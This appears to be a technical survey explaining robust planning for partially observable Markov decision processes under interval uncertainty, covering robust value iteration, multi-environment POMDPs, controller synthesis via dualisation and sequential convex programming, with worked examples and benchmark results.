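The physician should treat again to maximise the worst total reward, which occurs when the patient was healthy. Considering only future reward would lead the physician not to treat again. Rasouli and Saghafian therefore attach a "reward-to-reach" to each possible belief, which is the lowest expected reward the agent could have collected before reaching it. Dynamic programming then works under rectangularity, but it must plan over sets of beliefs and their reward-to-reach values, which is much harder than planning over single beliefs.

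### Robust value iteration

Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* keeps a single belief. Its central equation adds a minimum over nature's choices to the usual one:

V_n(b) = max_a min_P [ Σ_s b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ_z Pr(z | b, a, P) · V_(n+1)(b′) ]

Here n is the current step, P contains the transition and observation probabilities, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives under P after observation z.

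For this equation to be useful, V_n must still be a maximum of linear functions. That is not obvious, because a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. Osogami proves it by working backwards from the last step:

1. Write V_(n+1) as a maximum over vectors. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels against the probability of z. For a fixed P and a fixed choice of vectors, the expression in brackets is then linear in b.
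2. Swap the minimum over P and the maximum over vectors, using a minimax theorem. The theorem requires a convex uncertainty set. It also requires that the agent can average vectors, which corresponds to choosing between plans at random.
3. Nature now responds to a fixed plan. Under rectangularity it can do so separately in each state, so each plan gives a single vector:

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ · min_(P ∈ 𝒰_(s,a)) Σ_(s′,z) P(s′, z) · α_z(s′)

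The value V_n is the maximum over these vectors, so it is convex. For the obstacle robot with q in [0.7, 0.9], looking once and then passing has the vector (0.7, 0.7). With one look left, the robot should therefore pass at once if its belief in either side is above 0.7. If the designer had assumed q = 0.8, this threshold would have been 0.8.

Because the agent may average vectors, there can be infinitely many vectors, and V_n may be curved. An algorithm that keeps only finitely many vectors computes a lower bound on V_n. Osogami proves that the values converge as the horizon grows if γ is below 1. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 the error at least halves every 14 rounds.

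### The point-based version

At a given belief b and action a, the point-based version finds nature's worst choice by solving

minimise Σ_z U(z), subject to U(z) ≥ Σ_(s,s′) b(s) · P(s′, z | s, a) · α(s′) for every stored α

over the numbers U(z) and the admissible probabilities P. U(z) is the value after observation z, weighted by the probability of z. With interval uncertainty this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

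The algorithm then builds a new vector from nature's worst choice and one best stored vector per observation. This vector is exact at the belief b but can be too high at other beliefs. For example, in the two-signal model of Bovy and colleagues, after the signal "white", the agent believes that the state is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. Nature's worst choice makes actions a and b equally good, with an expected reward of 64 1/3 each. If the algorithm breaks this tie in favour of a, the new vector is about (61.5, 90). But an agent that knows the state is Y can guarantee only 66 2/3, so the entry of 90 for Y is not a valid lower bound.

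Averaging the vectors for a and b with weights 1/3 and 2/3 fixes the problem. The result, (66 2/3, 43 1/3), has the same value at b and is a valid lower bound everywhere. The weights come from the dual solution of the linear program, so the correction requires almost no extra computation.

Osogami tested the point-based version inside HSVI on one standard problem, Heaven and Hell. An agent must choose between two places, one heaven and the other hell, and can first make a detour to a sign that indicates which is which. The sign is wrong with a nominal probability of 0.1, but the true probability may be higher by up to a constant factor. The detour is worthwhile only if the sign is informative enough. The algorithm found a robust policy in 24 seconds, which is encouraging, but one small problem is not enough to show how well the method scales.

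### What nature must do and reveal

The method assumes dynamic uncertainty, a convex and rectangular uncertainty set, and a nature that chooses after seeing the agent's action. According to *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019), Osogami also assumes that the agent learns nature's probabilities at the end of each step. The agent can then apply Bayes' rule as usual.

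Without this information, the agent can use what Osogami calls the robust belief update, which applies Bayes' rule with nature's worst-case probabilities. The obstacle robot would then assume q = 0.7 after every reading, which is safe because a more reliable sensor only helps.

Computing robust plans over beliefs is not safe in general. In the two-signal model, the worst-case probabilities leave the agent indifferent between a and b after either signal. If the agent breaks these ties by a fixed rule, nature can exploit the rule, and the agent can guarantee at most 19.5, compared with the optimal guarantee of 65.5.

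The agent can still achieve 65.5 without learning nature's choices if it follows the plan behind its vector, including the plan's random choices. Each entry of a correctly built vector is already computed for nature's worst response to that plan, so the agent never needs to update a belief. It needs to know nature's choices only if it selects its actions from a belief as it goes along.

### Variants that change one assumption

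Nakao and colleagues keep the assumption that the agent learns the probabilities afterwards, but they limit what nature can do. In their "distributionally robust" model, nature picks a distribution that satisfies bounds on its moments, and the probabilities are then drawn from it. For example, the reliability of each look might deviate from 0.8 by at most 0.05 on average. Nature could then lower the reliability of one look in ten to 0.3 and leave the rest at 0.8, but the average reliability could not fall below 0.75.

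They call the assumption that the probabilities become known "rather restrictive" and give examples where it is plausible. In an epidemic, a health authority has to act before it knows how the disease will spread that week. Afterwards, data on humidity, travel and changes in the virus can help it infer the true probabilities. In tests on such a problem, their policies performed better than ordinary POMDP policies when the probabilities were wrong, and had lower costs than fully robust policies. Adding noise to the revealed probabilities made little difference.

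Saghafian's *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes* (2018) changes the objective. The agent maximises a weighted average of the worst and the best case,

w · (worst expected reward) + (1 − w) · (best expected reward)

Setting w = 1 gives the robust objective. With w = 0.5, a single look by the obstacle robot is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. This suits a decision-maker who finds the worst case too pessimistic, but the value is no longer a guarantee, and the value function is convex only under extra conditions.

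Rasouli and Saghafian drop the assumption that the agent learns nature's choices, but they then need the reward-to-reach. Nakao and colleagues say this version is computationally challenging for continuous uncertainty sets, even in very simple settings.

### Two candidate sensors

Static uncertainty needs a different approach, because the agent can learn about a model that stays the same. Suppose the obstacle robot has either a normal sensor, which is right with probability 0.9, or one that is wired backwards and is right with probability 0.2.

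The hidden state now has two parts, the side of the obstacle and the type of sensor. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| Hidden state | Start | After "left" | After "left", "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle left, normal sensor | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.540 |
| Obstacle right, normal sensor | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Obstacle left, reversed sensor | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
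| Obstacle right, reversed sensor | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.427 |

The second reading raises the belief in the normal sensor from 0.5 to 0.547, because the normal sensor gives matching readings more often. With enough readings, the robot can tell the two sensors apart. For example, it can take 100 readings and treat the sensor as normal if at least 86 of them indicate the same side. It then accepts the majority reading. Otherwise, it treats the sensor as reversed and accepts the minority reading. This rule succeeds with probability about 0.93 for the normal sensor and 0.92 for the reversed one.

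Under dynamic uncertainty, no rule could guarantee more than 0.5, for the same reason as with the two experts and the coin. Osogami's method would therefore give a far too pessimistic answer to this problem.

### From a list of models to an adversarial belief

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* by Bovy, Probine and colleagues applies this idea to any finite list of POMDPs that share the same states, actions and observations but may differ in their transition and observation probabilities, rewards and initial beliefs. The goal is a single policy that maximizes expected reward in the worst model.

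Their construction adds the model's number i to the state, which becomes a pair (s, i). The number never changes, and the agent never sees it. The result is a single POMDP with exact probabilities, in which nature chooses only the initial belief over i. They call this an adversarial-belief POMDP.

The α-vectors do not depend on the initial belief, so an algorithm can compute them as for any POMDP. It then finds the worst initial belief by solving

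min_b max_(α ∈ Γ) Σ_s α(s) · b(s)

where b ranges over the beliefs that nature may choose. This is a linear program, and its dual gives the agent's best response:

max_y min_s Σ_(α ∈ Γ) y(α) · α(s)

Here y is a probability distribution over the vectors, and s ranges over the starting states that nature may choose. The agent draws one vector from y at the start and follows that vector's plan for the whole run.

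In an example with one look, the sensor is either normal or reversed. Trusting the reading succeeds with probability 0.9 if the sensor is normal and 0.2 if it is reversed. Trusting the opposite of the reading succeeds with probability 0.1 if the sensor is normal and 0.8 if it is reversed. A designer who considers both sensors equally likely would trust the reading and expect to succeed with probability 0.55, but would succeed with probability only 0.2 if the sensor was reversed. The linear program chooses between the two plans with equal probability, which guarantees a success probability of 0.5. The worst-case belief assigns probability 3/7 to the normal sensor, which makes a single reading useless.

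The physician's problem also fits this pattern. When the plans are valued from the first visit, treating twice has the vector (−54.5, −30.25) and treating once has (−55, −30). The program chooses treating twice. It needs no separate reward-to-reach because each vector covers the entire plan.

For infinite horizons, the exact set of vectors can be infinite, so Bovy, Probine and colleagues adapt HSVI. Ordinary HSVI tightens its bounds at one fixed initial belief, but here the worst initial belief can change as the algorithm finds new plans. Their version, AB-HSVI, repeats two steps:

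1. Solve the linear program to find the worst initial belief for the current vectors.
2. Run one HSVI search from that belief and update both bounds.

The algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds at the worst belief differ by less than a tolerance ε. The agent can guarantee at least the lower bound by randomising over the stored plans. Nature can choose the worst belief to keep the agent's value at or below the upper bound. The optimal robust value therefore lies between the two bounds.

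### Benchmark results

Bovy, Probine and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on versions of RockSample in which the agent knows how many rocks are good but not which ones. Each possible set of good rocks is a separate model. The table shows the results for a 3×3 grid with one good rock, where each model has 19 states.

| Candidate models | Robust value | Optimal value if the model is known | Worst value after assuming the wrong model | Time, robust | Time, all models separately |
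|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.55 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 | 42 s | 20 s |
| 3 | 14.17 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 | 775 s | 44 s |
| 4 | 14.37 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 | 2,841 s | 44 s |

The robust policy gives up little reward here. It earns at least 79 per cent of the most an agent could earn if it knew the true model, while an agent that assumes the wrong model can lose money. The much larger drawback is computing time, which rises steeply with the number of models. With five models, the algorithm did not finish within the one-hour limit, and its bounds were still 5.16 apart.

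The layout of the problem also strongly affects running time. With two models on a 4×4 grid, AB-HSVI took 131 seconds when the rocks were near the starting point and 1,589 seconds when they were far away. It solved a 7×7 grid with 99 states per model in 21 minutes when the rocks were nearby, but failed to finish on a 5×5 grid when they were distant.

The second benchmark comes from bird conservation. Experts disagree about how well controlling feral cats protects an endangered species and about how reliably observers can judge its population size. With three states, three actions and three experts, AB-HSVI took 59 seconds when the experts disagreed only about transitions, 85 seconds when they disagreed only about observations, and 34 minutes when they disagreed about both. It did not finish any of the instances with four or five states within an hour.

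These times are for deliberately hard instances. Of 100 random three-state problems with uncertain transitions, 65 took less than 30 seconds each. The bird problems were usually easier to solve when the disagreement was about observations (five of seven instances solved) than when it was about transitions (two of seven).

Bovy, Probine and colleagues can move all differences in observations between models into the transitions with only a polynomial increase in size. The reverse conversion can increase the size much more because it simulates every model side by side, using the model's number to determine which copy produces the observations and rewards. Four models with 19 states each would need 19⁴ = 130,321 states.

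### Limits on size

A finite list of models can only approximate an interval of probabilities. Ten values for each of five unknown probabilities give 100,000 models, and AB-HSVI struggles with five models. Bovy, Probine and colleagues name scalability as their main limitation and suggest policy gradients, which improve a policy in small steps, as one way to address it. Robust value iteration handles intervals directly, but it must solve an optimisation problem for every belief and action in every round, and the number of vectors it needs may have no limit.

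Much of this work may be unnecessary. The policies that AB-HSVI produces are already a kind of finite-state controller, in which each vector acts as a memory node with an action and a next vector for every observation. Approximating V well across many beliefs can require a great many vectors, even if a small controller would meet the specification. The obstacle robot, for example, needs only five nodes to guarantee a success probability of 0.927.

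An algorithm can instead fix the number of nodes and search for the controller directly, without computing V. In Suilen's timeline of the field, such methods, based on convex optimisation, appear in 2020 and 2021, after Osogami's value iteration.

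## How does the search for a controller become a finite optimisation problem?

Once a designer fixes the number of memory nodes, the only unknowns are the finitely many probabilities with which the controller picks each action and each next node. Cubuktepe and colleagues write the search for these probabilities as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, then rewrite it as an equivalent problem with finitely many.

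### Moving the memory into the state

The first step makes the memory part of the POMDP. Junges and colleagues call their construction the k-unfolding. Its states are the same pairs (s, n) as in the product model, but the controller's choices are still open. Each observation includes the current node, and each action combines an ordinary action with a choice of next node. A memoryless policy on the unfolded model can therefore do exactly what a controller with k nodes can do on the original one.

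A three-node controller for the obstacle robot has to handle nine situations, and in each one it chooses among nine pairs of action and next node. A randomised controller gives each pair a probability. The nine probabilities in each situation must add up to one, which leaves eight free, so the controller has 72 unknown numbers.

The construction works only if the next node may depend on the action. Under some definitions, the memory update must be the same whichever action the controller picks, so the action and next node can no longer be chosen freely as a pair. If the update uses the observation that follows the action, the designer can add an intermediate state after each action to give the memory time to update.

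The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of nodes. In a small maze benchmark, Junges and colleagues count 8 unknowns for one node, 49 for two, 219 for four and 919 for eight. Restricting the four-node memory to a counter, which either stays at its node or moves on to the next, reduces the number of unknowns from 219 to 81.

### Controllers as parameters of a Markov chain

Leaving the controller's probabilities as symbols turns a POMDP into a parametric Markov chain, so choosing a controller means choosing values for the parameters. Junges and colleagues prove that filling in the parameters gives exactly the chains that controllers with k nodes produce. States that look the same to the agent have the same parameters.

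The obstacle robot shows what such a parameter can do. Under the rule with a required lead of 2, the robot has three nodes and passes as soon as the side that is ahead by one gets another reading. Suppose that it now passes only with probability x at that point, and otherwise looks again and stays at the same node. With q = 0.7, its success probability is

(0.343 + 0.147x) / (0.37 + 0.21x)

With x = 1, this is the old rule and the value is 0.845. With x = 0.1, the value is 0.915, so three nodes are enough to meet the threshold of 0.9, whereas the deterministic counting rule needed five. The robot takes longer to act, with the average number of looks rising from about 3.4 to about 23. Waiting helps because a lead for the wrong side is more likely to disappear before the robot acts on it. A less reliable reading is still worse at every node, so q = 0.7 remains the worst case.

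Finding the values of x that meet the threshold is a small parameter synthesis problem, and the solution here is every positive x up to about 0.238. Junges and colleagues call a set of controllers "permissive" if every controller in it meets the specification. Such a set shows how far a designer can alter a controller without losing the guarantee.

Because of this link, tools for parametric Markov chains can also be used on POMDPs. Parameter lifting, for example, can prove that no controller with a given number of nodes meets a threshold. Writing out the success probability as a formula, as above, works only for small problems. For a network benchmark with 2,729 states and a single memory node, Junges and colleagues obtained formulas with roughly a million terms.

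An optimisation program avoids the giant formula by giving every state its own value variable and relating it to the values of its successors.

### The full program

The program for an uncertain POMDP has two kinds of variables. The policy variable σ(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the value variable r(s) is a lower bound on the worst-case expected reward from s onwards. The states here are those of the unfolded model, and all rewards are nonnegative. In the notation used so far, the program is:

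maximise r(s_I), subject to

- r(s_I) ≥ κ
- r(s) = 0 for every goal state s
- Σ_a σ(s, a) = 1 for every state s, with every σ(s, a) > 0
- σ(s, a) = σ(s′, a) for every action a, whenever O(s) = O(s′)
- r(s) ≤ Σ_a σ(s, a) · [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′) ] for every other state s and every P ∈ 𝒫

The first constraint is the specification, and for the obstacle robot κ is the required success probability.

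The hidden state enters the program only through the fourth constraint, which forces the agent to act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. For the obstacle robot, when the reading is "left", the policy must be the same whether the obstacle is on the left or on the right. Without this constraint, the best policy could pick the best action in each state.

The last constraint is an inequality version of the robust Bellman equation. If every run eventually reaches a goal state, r(s) can be lower than the true worst-case value but never higher. Otherwise, r(s) can be too high. For a robot that looks forever, for example, the constraint only requires each value to be at most an average of the same values. Any constant satisfies this, so the program could assign the robot a value that indicates success even though it never passes. Requiring every action to have positive probability rules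 out this policy.

Requiring every action to have positive probability does little to limit what a controller can achieve. For ordinary POMDPs, Junges and colleagues prove that if some controller with k nodes succeeds with probability above a threshold, then so does one that gives every action positive probability. Solvers cannot handle a strict inequality directly, so in practice a designer sets a small minimum probability for each action.

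As in the product model, nature can pick different probabilities at different memory nodes, so the guarantee is safe but may be pessimistic.

### Two separate difficulties

The program is nonconvex because the value constraint multiplies policy variables by value variables. In a convex problem, every point on the straight line between two solutions of the constraints is also a solution. The product in a constraint such as r ≤ y · z breaks this property, because the constraint allows r = y = z = 0 and r = y = z = 1 but not their midpoint, where r is 0.5 and y · z is only 0.25. A solver that improves a controller in small steps can therefore get stuck at one that no small change improves, even if a very different controller is better. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (2021) notes that quadratic programs of this kind are NP-hard.

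The program is also semi-infinite, meaning it has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. This is because the value constraint must hold for every value of q in an interval such as [0.7, 0.9].

In the program as written, both difficulties occur in the same constraint, which multiplies a policy variable, an uncertain probability and a value variable. Cubuktepe and colleagues separate the two difficulties by changing the model.

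### Simple uncertain POMDPs

An uncertain POMDP is "binary" if no state has more than two actions. A binary uncertain POMDP is "simple" if, in every state with two actions, each action leads to a single next state with probability 1. Outcomes can therefore be uncertain only in states with one action.

Junges and colleagues show how to bring any POMDP into this form:

1. Split a choice among many actions into a series of choices between two, with a new state for each intermediate stage.
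2. After each action with a random outcome, insert a new state that has only one action, and move the random outcome there.

The obstacle robot can look, pass on the left or pass on the right. In the simple version, it first chooses between looking and passing and then, if it passes, chooses a side. A policy that looks with probability 0.9 and passes on each side with probability 0.05 becomes one that passes with probability 0.1 and then picks each side with probability 0.5. Choosing to look always leads to a new state, where the sensor produces its reading. Without extra memory, the robot's model grows from 9 states to 21.

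If two states share an observation, the new states created from them must share one too, so that the agent gains no extra information. The construction preserves what policies can do only if they are memoryless, so the designer has to unfold any memory into the POMDP first.

In a simple model, the value constraint splits into two parts. For every state s with a choice,

r(s) ≤ Σ_a σ(s, a) · [ R(s, a) + r(s_a) ]

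where s_a is the state to which action a leads. For every state s with uncertain outcomes and every P ∈ 𝒫,

r(s) ≤ R(s) + Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · r(s′)

The constraints for choices contain products of variables but no uncertain probabilities. There are infinitely many constraints for uncertain outcomes, but each is linear because, for a given P, it only multiplies value variables by constants. The optimal value stays the same because, under rectangularity, nature already chose a separate distribution for each action.

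### Dualisation

Consider a state with uncertain outcomes whose successors have the values v₁, …, v_n and the probability intervals [a_i, b_i]. Nature picks probabilities u_i to

minimise Σ u_i · v_i, subject to a_i ≤ u_i ≤ b_i and Σ u_i = 1

The designer needs r(s) − R(s) to be at most this minimum. Linear programming duality replaces nature's minimum with a maximum over other variables, which the solver can safely choose. If the u_i were ordinary variables in the program, the solver would choose the probabilities that give the agent the highest reward, because it maximises the reward.

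The new variables are called multipliers, and there is one for each of nature's constraints. Let λ belong to the condition that the probabilities add up to one, ℓ_i to the lower bound a_i and h_i to the upper bound b_i. λ can have either sign, while ℓ_i and h_i must be at least zero. Suppose that for every successor

λ + ℓ_i − h_i ≤ v_i

Then every admissible choice by nature satisfies

Σ u_i · v_i ≥ Σ u_i · (λ + ℓ_i − h_i) = λ + Σ ℓ_i · u_i − Σ h_i · u_i ≥ λ + Σ ℓ_i · a_i − Σ h_i · b_i

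The first inequality holds because probabilities are never negative, and the equality holds because they add up to one. The last inequality replaces each u_i by its lower bound where it helps the agent and by its upper bound where it hurts the agent.

The expression on the right no longer contains nature's probabilities, so any suitable multipliers prove a lower bound for all of them at once. Strong duality, a standard theorem of linear programming, adds that the best multipliers reach nature's minimum exactly. The infinitely many constraints for state s therefore hold if and only if some multipliers satisfy

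- r(s) ≤ R(s) + λ + Σ ℓ_i · a_i − Σ h_i · b_i
- λ + ℓ_i − h_i ≤ r(s_i) for every successor s_i
- ℓ_i ≥ 0 and h_i ≥ 0 for every i

All of these are linear, because the interval bounds are constants.

The earlier example with three successors had values 10, 4 and 0 and intervals [0.2, 0.6], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.5]. Take λ = 4, ℓ₁ = 6 and h₃ = 4, and set the other multipliers to zero. The conditions hold with equality, since 4 + 6 = 10, 4 = 4 and 4 − 4 = 0. The bound is

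4 + 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.5 = 3.2

which is the value that the greedy rule found. Other multipliers give weaker bounds. With λ = 0, ℓ₁ = 10 and ℓ₂ = 4, for example, the bound is only 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4. A solver that picks poor multipliers can thus understate what a controller achieves but never overstate it.

The best multipliers also show which bounds affect the worst case most. Since ℓ₁ is 6, raising the first lower bound from 0.20 to 0.21 would raise the worst case by 0.06, while lowering the third upper bound by 0.01 would raise it by only 0.04. An engineer could use these numbers to decide which probability to measure more precisely.

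The same argument covers any polytope. If the admissible probabilities are the vectors u with Cu + g ≥ 0, and v is the vector of successor values, the constraints become

r(s) ≤ R(s) − μᵀg, Cᵀμ = v, μ ≥ 0

The constraints printed in the paper by Cubuktepe and colleagues have + μᵀg and Cᵀμ + v = 0 instead. These appear to be the signs for an agent facing the largest value of Σ u_i · v_i, not the smallest. With them, a solver could make the right-hand side arbitrarily large by increasing the multipliers for the lower and upper bounds of the same interval together, so the constraint would not limit r(s). *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* applies the same technique to visible states, and its signs agree with the derivation above.

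For a state with n successors, dualisation adds 2n + 1 multipliers and replaces the infinite family of constraints with n + 1 constraints, not counting the sign conditions. This makes the program finite, and the only remaining difficulty is the products of variables in the constraints for choices.

### Listing the corners instead

A year earlier, Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, made the constraints finite in a different way. A linear expression over a polytope takes its worst value at a corner, so it is enough to write one constraint for each corner. The polytope in the three-successor example has six corners:

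| Probabilities of the successors worth 10, 4 and 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.8 |

The smallest value is again 3.2. With so few successors, six constraints are no worse than the dual version's four constraints and seven multipliers. But the number of corners can grow exponentially. If n successors each have probability 1/n, give or take the same small margin, there are 252 corners for n = 10 and 184,756 for n = 20. The dual version needs 21 constraints and 41 multipliers for n = 20.

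The 2020 program also does not separate actions from outcomes. Each value constraint covers all the actions in a state, so the program needs a copy of the constraint for every combination of the actions' corners. A state with four actions and six corners per action could need 6⁴ = 1,296 constraints. In a simple model, each action leads to its own outcome state, so no constraint has to combine corners from different actions.

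How much this matters depends on the number of successors. In an aircraft model with 175,861 states, Suilen and colleagues needed 214,448 constraints for exact probabilities and 399,004 for intervals, less than twice as many. Widening the intervals did not change the number of constraints, because it moves the corners without adding any.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* compares the two approaches directly, but for visible states and a different task: allowing as many actions as possible in each state. In its aircraft models, the number in the first column controls how many successors each action has.

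| Model | States | Constraints, corners | Constraints, dual | Time, corners | Time, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 10 | 328 | 110,398 | 31,010 | 4.3 s | 7.7 s |
| Aircraft, 12 | 453 | 585,749 | 41,507 | 22.7 s | 5.6 s |
| Aircraft, 14 | 640 | 2,814,507 | 60,163 | 145.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Vehicle, 7 | 567 | 2,858 | 22,071 | 2,564.7 s | 4,030.2 s |

Dualisation performs clearly better on the larger aircraft models. In the vehicle model, where actions have few successors, listing the corners gives a smaller program that solves faster. Cubuktepe and colleagues are right that their formulation is "exponentially smaller" in the worst case, but many robots and sensors don't reach that case because they have only two or three possible outcomes per action.

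### Making the products convex

Suilen and colleagues handle the products with the convex-concave procedure, which *Synthesis in pMDPs* (2018) had already applied to MDPs with unknown parameters. Take a requirement that limits expected cost. Let y be a policy variable, z the cost variable of a successor and 2d the transition probability between them. Their product can be rewritten as

2d · y · z = d · (y + z)² − d · (y² + z²)

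The term d · (y + z)² is convex, so solvers can handle it. The other term is concave. The procedure replaces it by its tangent at the previous solution (ŷ, ẑ), which is

d · (ŷ² + ẑ²) − 2d · (ŷ · y + ẑ · z)

A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the new expression is never less than the cost. It exceeds the cost by exactly d · [(y − ŷ)² + (z − ẑ)²], which is small near the previous solution and grows with the distance from it.

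Suppose the transition is certain, so d = 0.5, and the previous solution had an action probability of 0.5 and a successor cost of 4. If these move to 0.6 and 3, the true product is 1.8, but the approximation is 2.305. With a smaller step to 0.52 and 3.8, the true product is 1.976 and the approximation is 1.996.

The approximation is conservative, so any policy that satisfies the convex constraints also satisfies the original ones. However, the convex constraints may have no solution even if the original ones do, so the program allows violations but adds a penalty for them to the objective. Each round solves the convex program and builds the next one around the result. If all violations fall to zero, the policy is valid. Suilen and colleagues also compute each policy's exact worst-case value after every round. This often lets them stop earlier, because a policy can meet the specification while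 the convex program still has violations.

The program can include several requirements at once, such as a minimum success probability and a maximum expected cost. Each has its own value variables and so its own worst case. Suppose the obstacle robot with x = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and need at most 25 looks on average. Nature minimises the success probability by choosing q = 0.7 everywhere, which gives 0.915. It maximises the expected number of looks, at about 23.7, by choosing q = 0.9 when the wrong side is ahead, because a correct reading then returns the robot to "level", while a wrong one might end the run. The controller therefore meets both requirements.

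Even with finitely many constraints, the 2020 method solves a quadratic program in every round. Cubuktepe and colleagues replace each product with a linear approximation, so each round solves only a linear program. This approximation can overestimate or underestimate the product, so a solution to the linear program may not solve the original problem.

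## How well does sequential convex programming work?

Cubuktepe and colleagues solve the finite but nonconvex program with sequential convex programming, which solves a series of convex approximations, each built around the previous solution. They used it to find controllers for models with hundreds of thousands of states. However, the method can stop at a poor controller, and it does not prove that no better one exists.

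### The algorithm

The search starts from a policy that gives every action the same probability. It also needs a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move in one round. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the current policy's robust value, and the worst-case value of every state, by robust evaluation.
2. If the robust value meets the threshold κ, return the policy and stop.
3. If the robust value is higher than the best so far, accept the policy and enlarge the trust region. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted policy and shrink the trust region.
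4. Replace each product of variables by a linear approximation around the accepted policy and its values.
5. Solve the resulting linear program and read off a new policy.

The search gives up when the trust region has become tiny.

The approximation in step 4 concerns products y · z, where y is the probability of an action and z is the value of the state it leads to. If the accepted policy has the numbers ŷ and ẑ, the linear version is

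y · z ≈ ŷ · z + ẑ · y − ŷ · ẑ

Suppose the current policy takes an action with probability ŷ = 0.5 and the next state has value ẑ = 10. If a new policy changes these to y = 0.6 and z = 12, the approximation gives 6 + 6 − 5 = 7.0, while the true product is 7.2. If the value instead falls to z = 8, the approximation gives 5.0 and the true product is 4.8. The true product minus the approximation is always (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ), which can be positive or negative.

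The convex-concave procedure of 2020 errs in only one direction, but its error is always at least as large as that of the linear approximation, because |ab| is at most (a² + b²)/2 for any two numbers a and b. In the earlier example, where the true product is 1.8, the convex-concave procedure gives 2.305 and the linear approximation gives 1.9.

As in the 2020 method, the solver may violate constraints, including the requirement to reach κ, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Cubuktepe and colleagues set the penalty at 10,000 per unit of violation. A violation of 0.001 therefore incurs a penalty of 10, while the success probability can add at most 1 to the objective.

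With a trust region of size δ, each policy probability and each value can change by a factor of at most 1 + δ in either direction. Because this limit is multiplicative, every action's probability stays above zero, as the program requires. In the experiments, δ starts at 1.5, grows by a factor of 1.5 after each accepted policy, and shrinks by the same factor after each rejected one. The search ends once δ is at most 0.0001, which takes 24 consecutive rejections from the starting value.

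Shrinking the step helps because the error falls faster than the predicted gain. In the first example, a half-sized step to 0.55 and 11 halves the predicted gain, from 2 to 1, but cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05. So if a nearby policy is better to first order, a small enough step toward it will improve on the current policy.

The paper contains two apparent misprints. Some of its linearised constraints multiply by the policy variable twice, and its pseudocode compares the robust value with an undefined λ instead of κ. Suilen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025), covers the same method and gives the linearised constraint with a single factor of the policy variable.

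### One round for the obstacle robot

Suppose the designer has settled on the three-node controller and only has to choose x, the probability that the robot passes when the side that is ahead gets another reading. The required success probability is 0.9.

The search starts at x = 0.5, where the robust value is 0.877. This is too low, but it is the best so far, so the algorithm accepts the policy and enlarges the trust region to 2.25. Probabilities may now change by a factor of up to 3.25. The linear program returns the smallest x allowed, 0.5/3.25 or about 0.154, and predicts a success probability of 0.904. Robust evaluation gives 0.909, so the search stops after one linear program.

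This is an easy case with one unknown. The full three-node controller has 72, and some of their effects work against each other.

### What a success proves, and what a failure does not

A success is trustworthy because step 1 evaluates the resulting policy against the whole uncertainty set, without relying on the linear program. Approximation errors, leftover violations and an unlucky starting point can still lead to a bad policy, but this check would detect it. Earlier versions of sequential convex programming had no such check.

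For a controller with memory, the check gives a safe lower bound for the product model. This bound also holds under dynamic uncertainty, although Suilen describes the method as limited to static uncertainty.

A failure has no such meaning, because the search can end at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Suppose an agent without memory has to press one of two buttons three times and cannot tell the presses apart. Pressing A three times pays 10, and pressing B three times pays 6. Two presses of B and one of A pay 5, in any order, and everything else pays nothing. If the agent presses B with probability p, its expected reward is

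6p³ + 15p²(1−p) + 10(1−p)³

This value is 3.875 at the uniform start, p = 0.5, and rises as p increases. The search therefore moves towards B, improves in every round and ends near 6. With a threshold of 8, it would report no solution, although always pressing A earns 10. If it had started with p below about 0.478, it would have moved towards A.

Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest running the algorithm again from a different starting policy when it fails. Repeated failures do not prove that the threshold cannot be met. Proving that requires an upper bound from another method, such as the value when the agent can see the state.

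### Steering a spacecraft between orbits

The first of the two case studies concerns a spacecraft that orbits the earth on one of 36 predefined trajectories. It has to complete an orbit without a close encounter with another object. It uses no fuel while it stays on a trajectory. To avoid an object, it can switch to another trajectory wherever the two come within 250 kilometres of each other, but a switch may put it on the wrong one.

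The spacecraft can tell only 40 positions apart on each trajectory, which gives 1,440 observations in total. The model divides each trajectory into 200 or 600 time steps, so about five or fifteen steps share each observation. The probabilities of switching to the intended trajectory and of locating the other objects correctly both lie in [0.50, 0.95].

| Time steps per trajectory | Memory nodes | States | Transitions |
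|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 36,048 | 65,263 |
| 200 | 5 | 349,480 | 698,960 |
| 600 | 1 | 108,000 | 195,573 |
| 600 | 2 | 342,750 | 665,073 |

After 20 minutes of computation, the larger models had produced better policies than the smallest one. The clearest comparison is between one memory node (no memory) and five at 200 time steps, because only the controller differs. In the trajectories Cubuktepe and colleagues plot, the spacecraft switches 17 times without memory and 4 times with five nodes. The average trajectory length falls from 375 to 188.

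Policies computed for exact probabilities all missed the objective when tested on the uncertain models, and ignoring the uncertainty raised the probability of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points. The interval is very wide, though, and at its lower end half of the attempts to switch go wrong.

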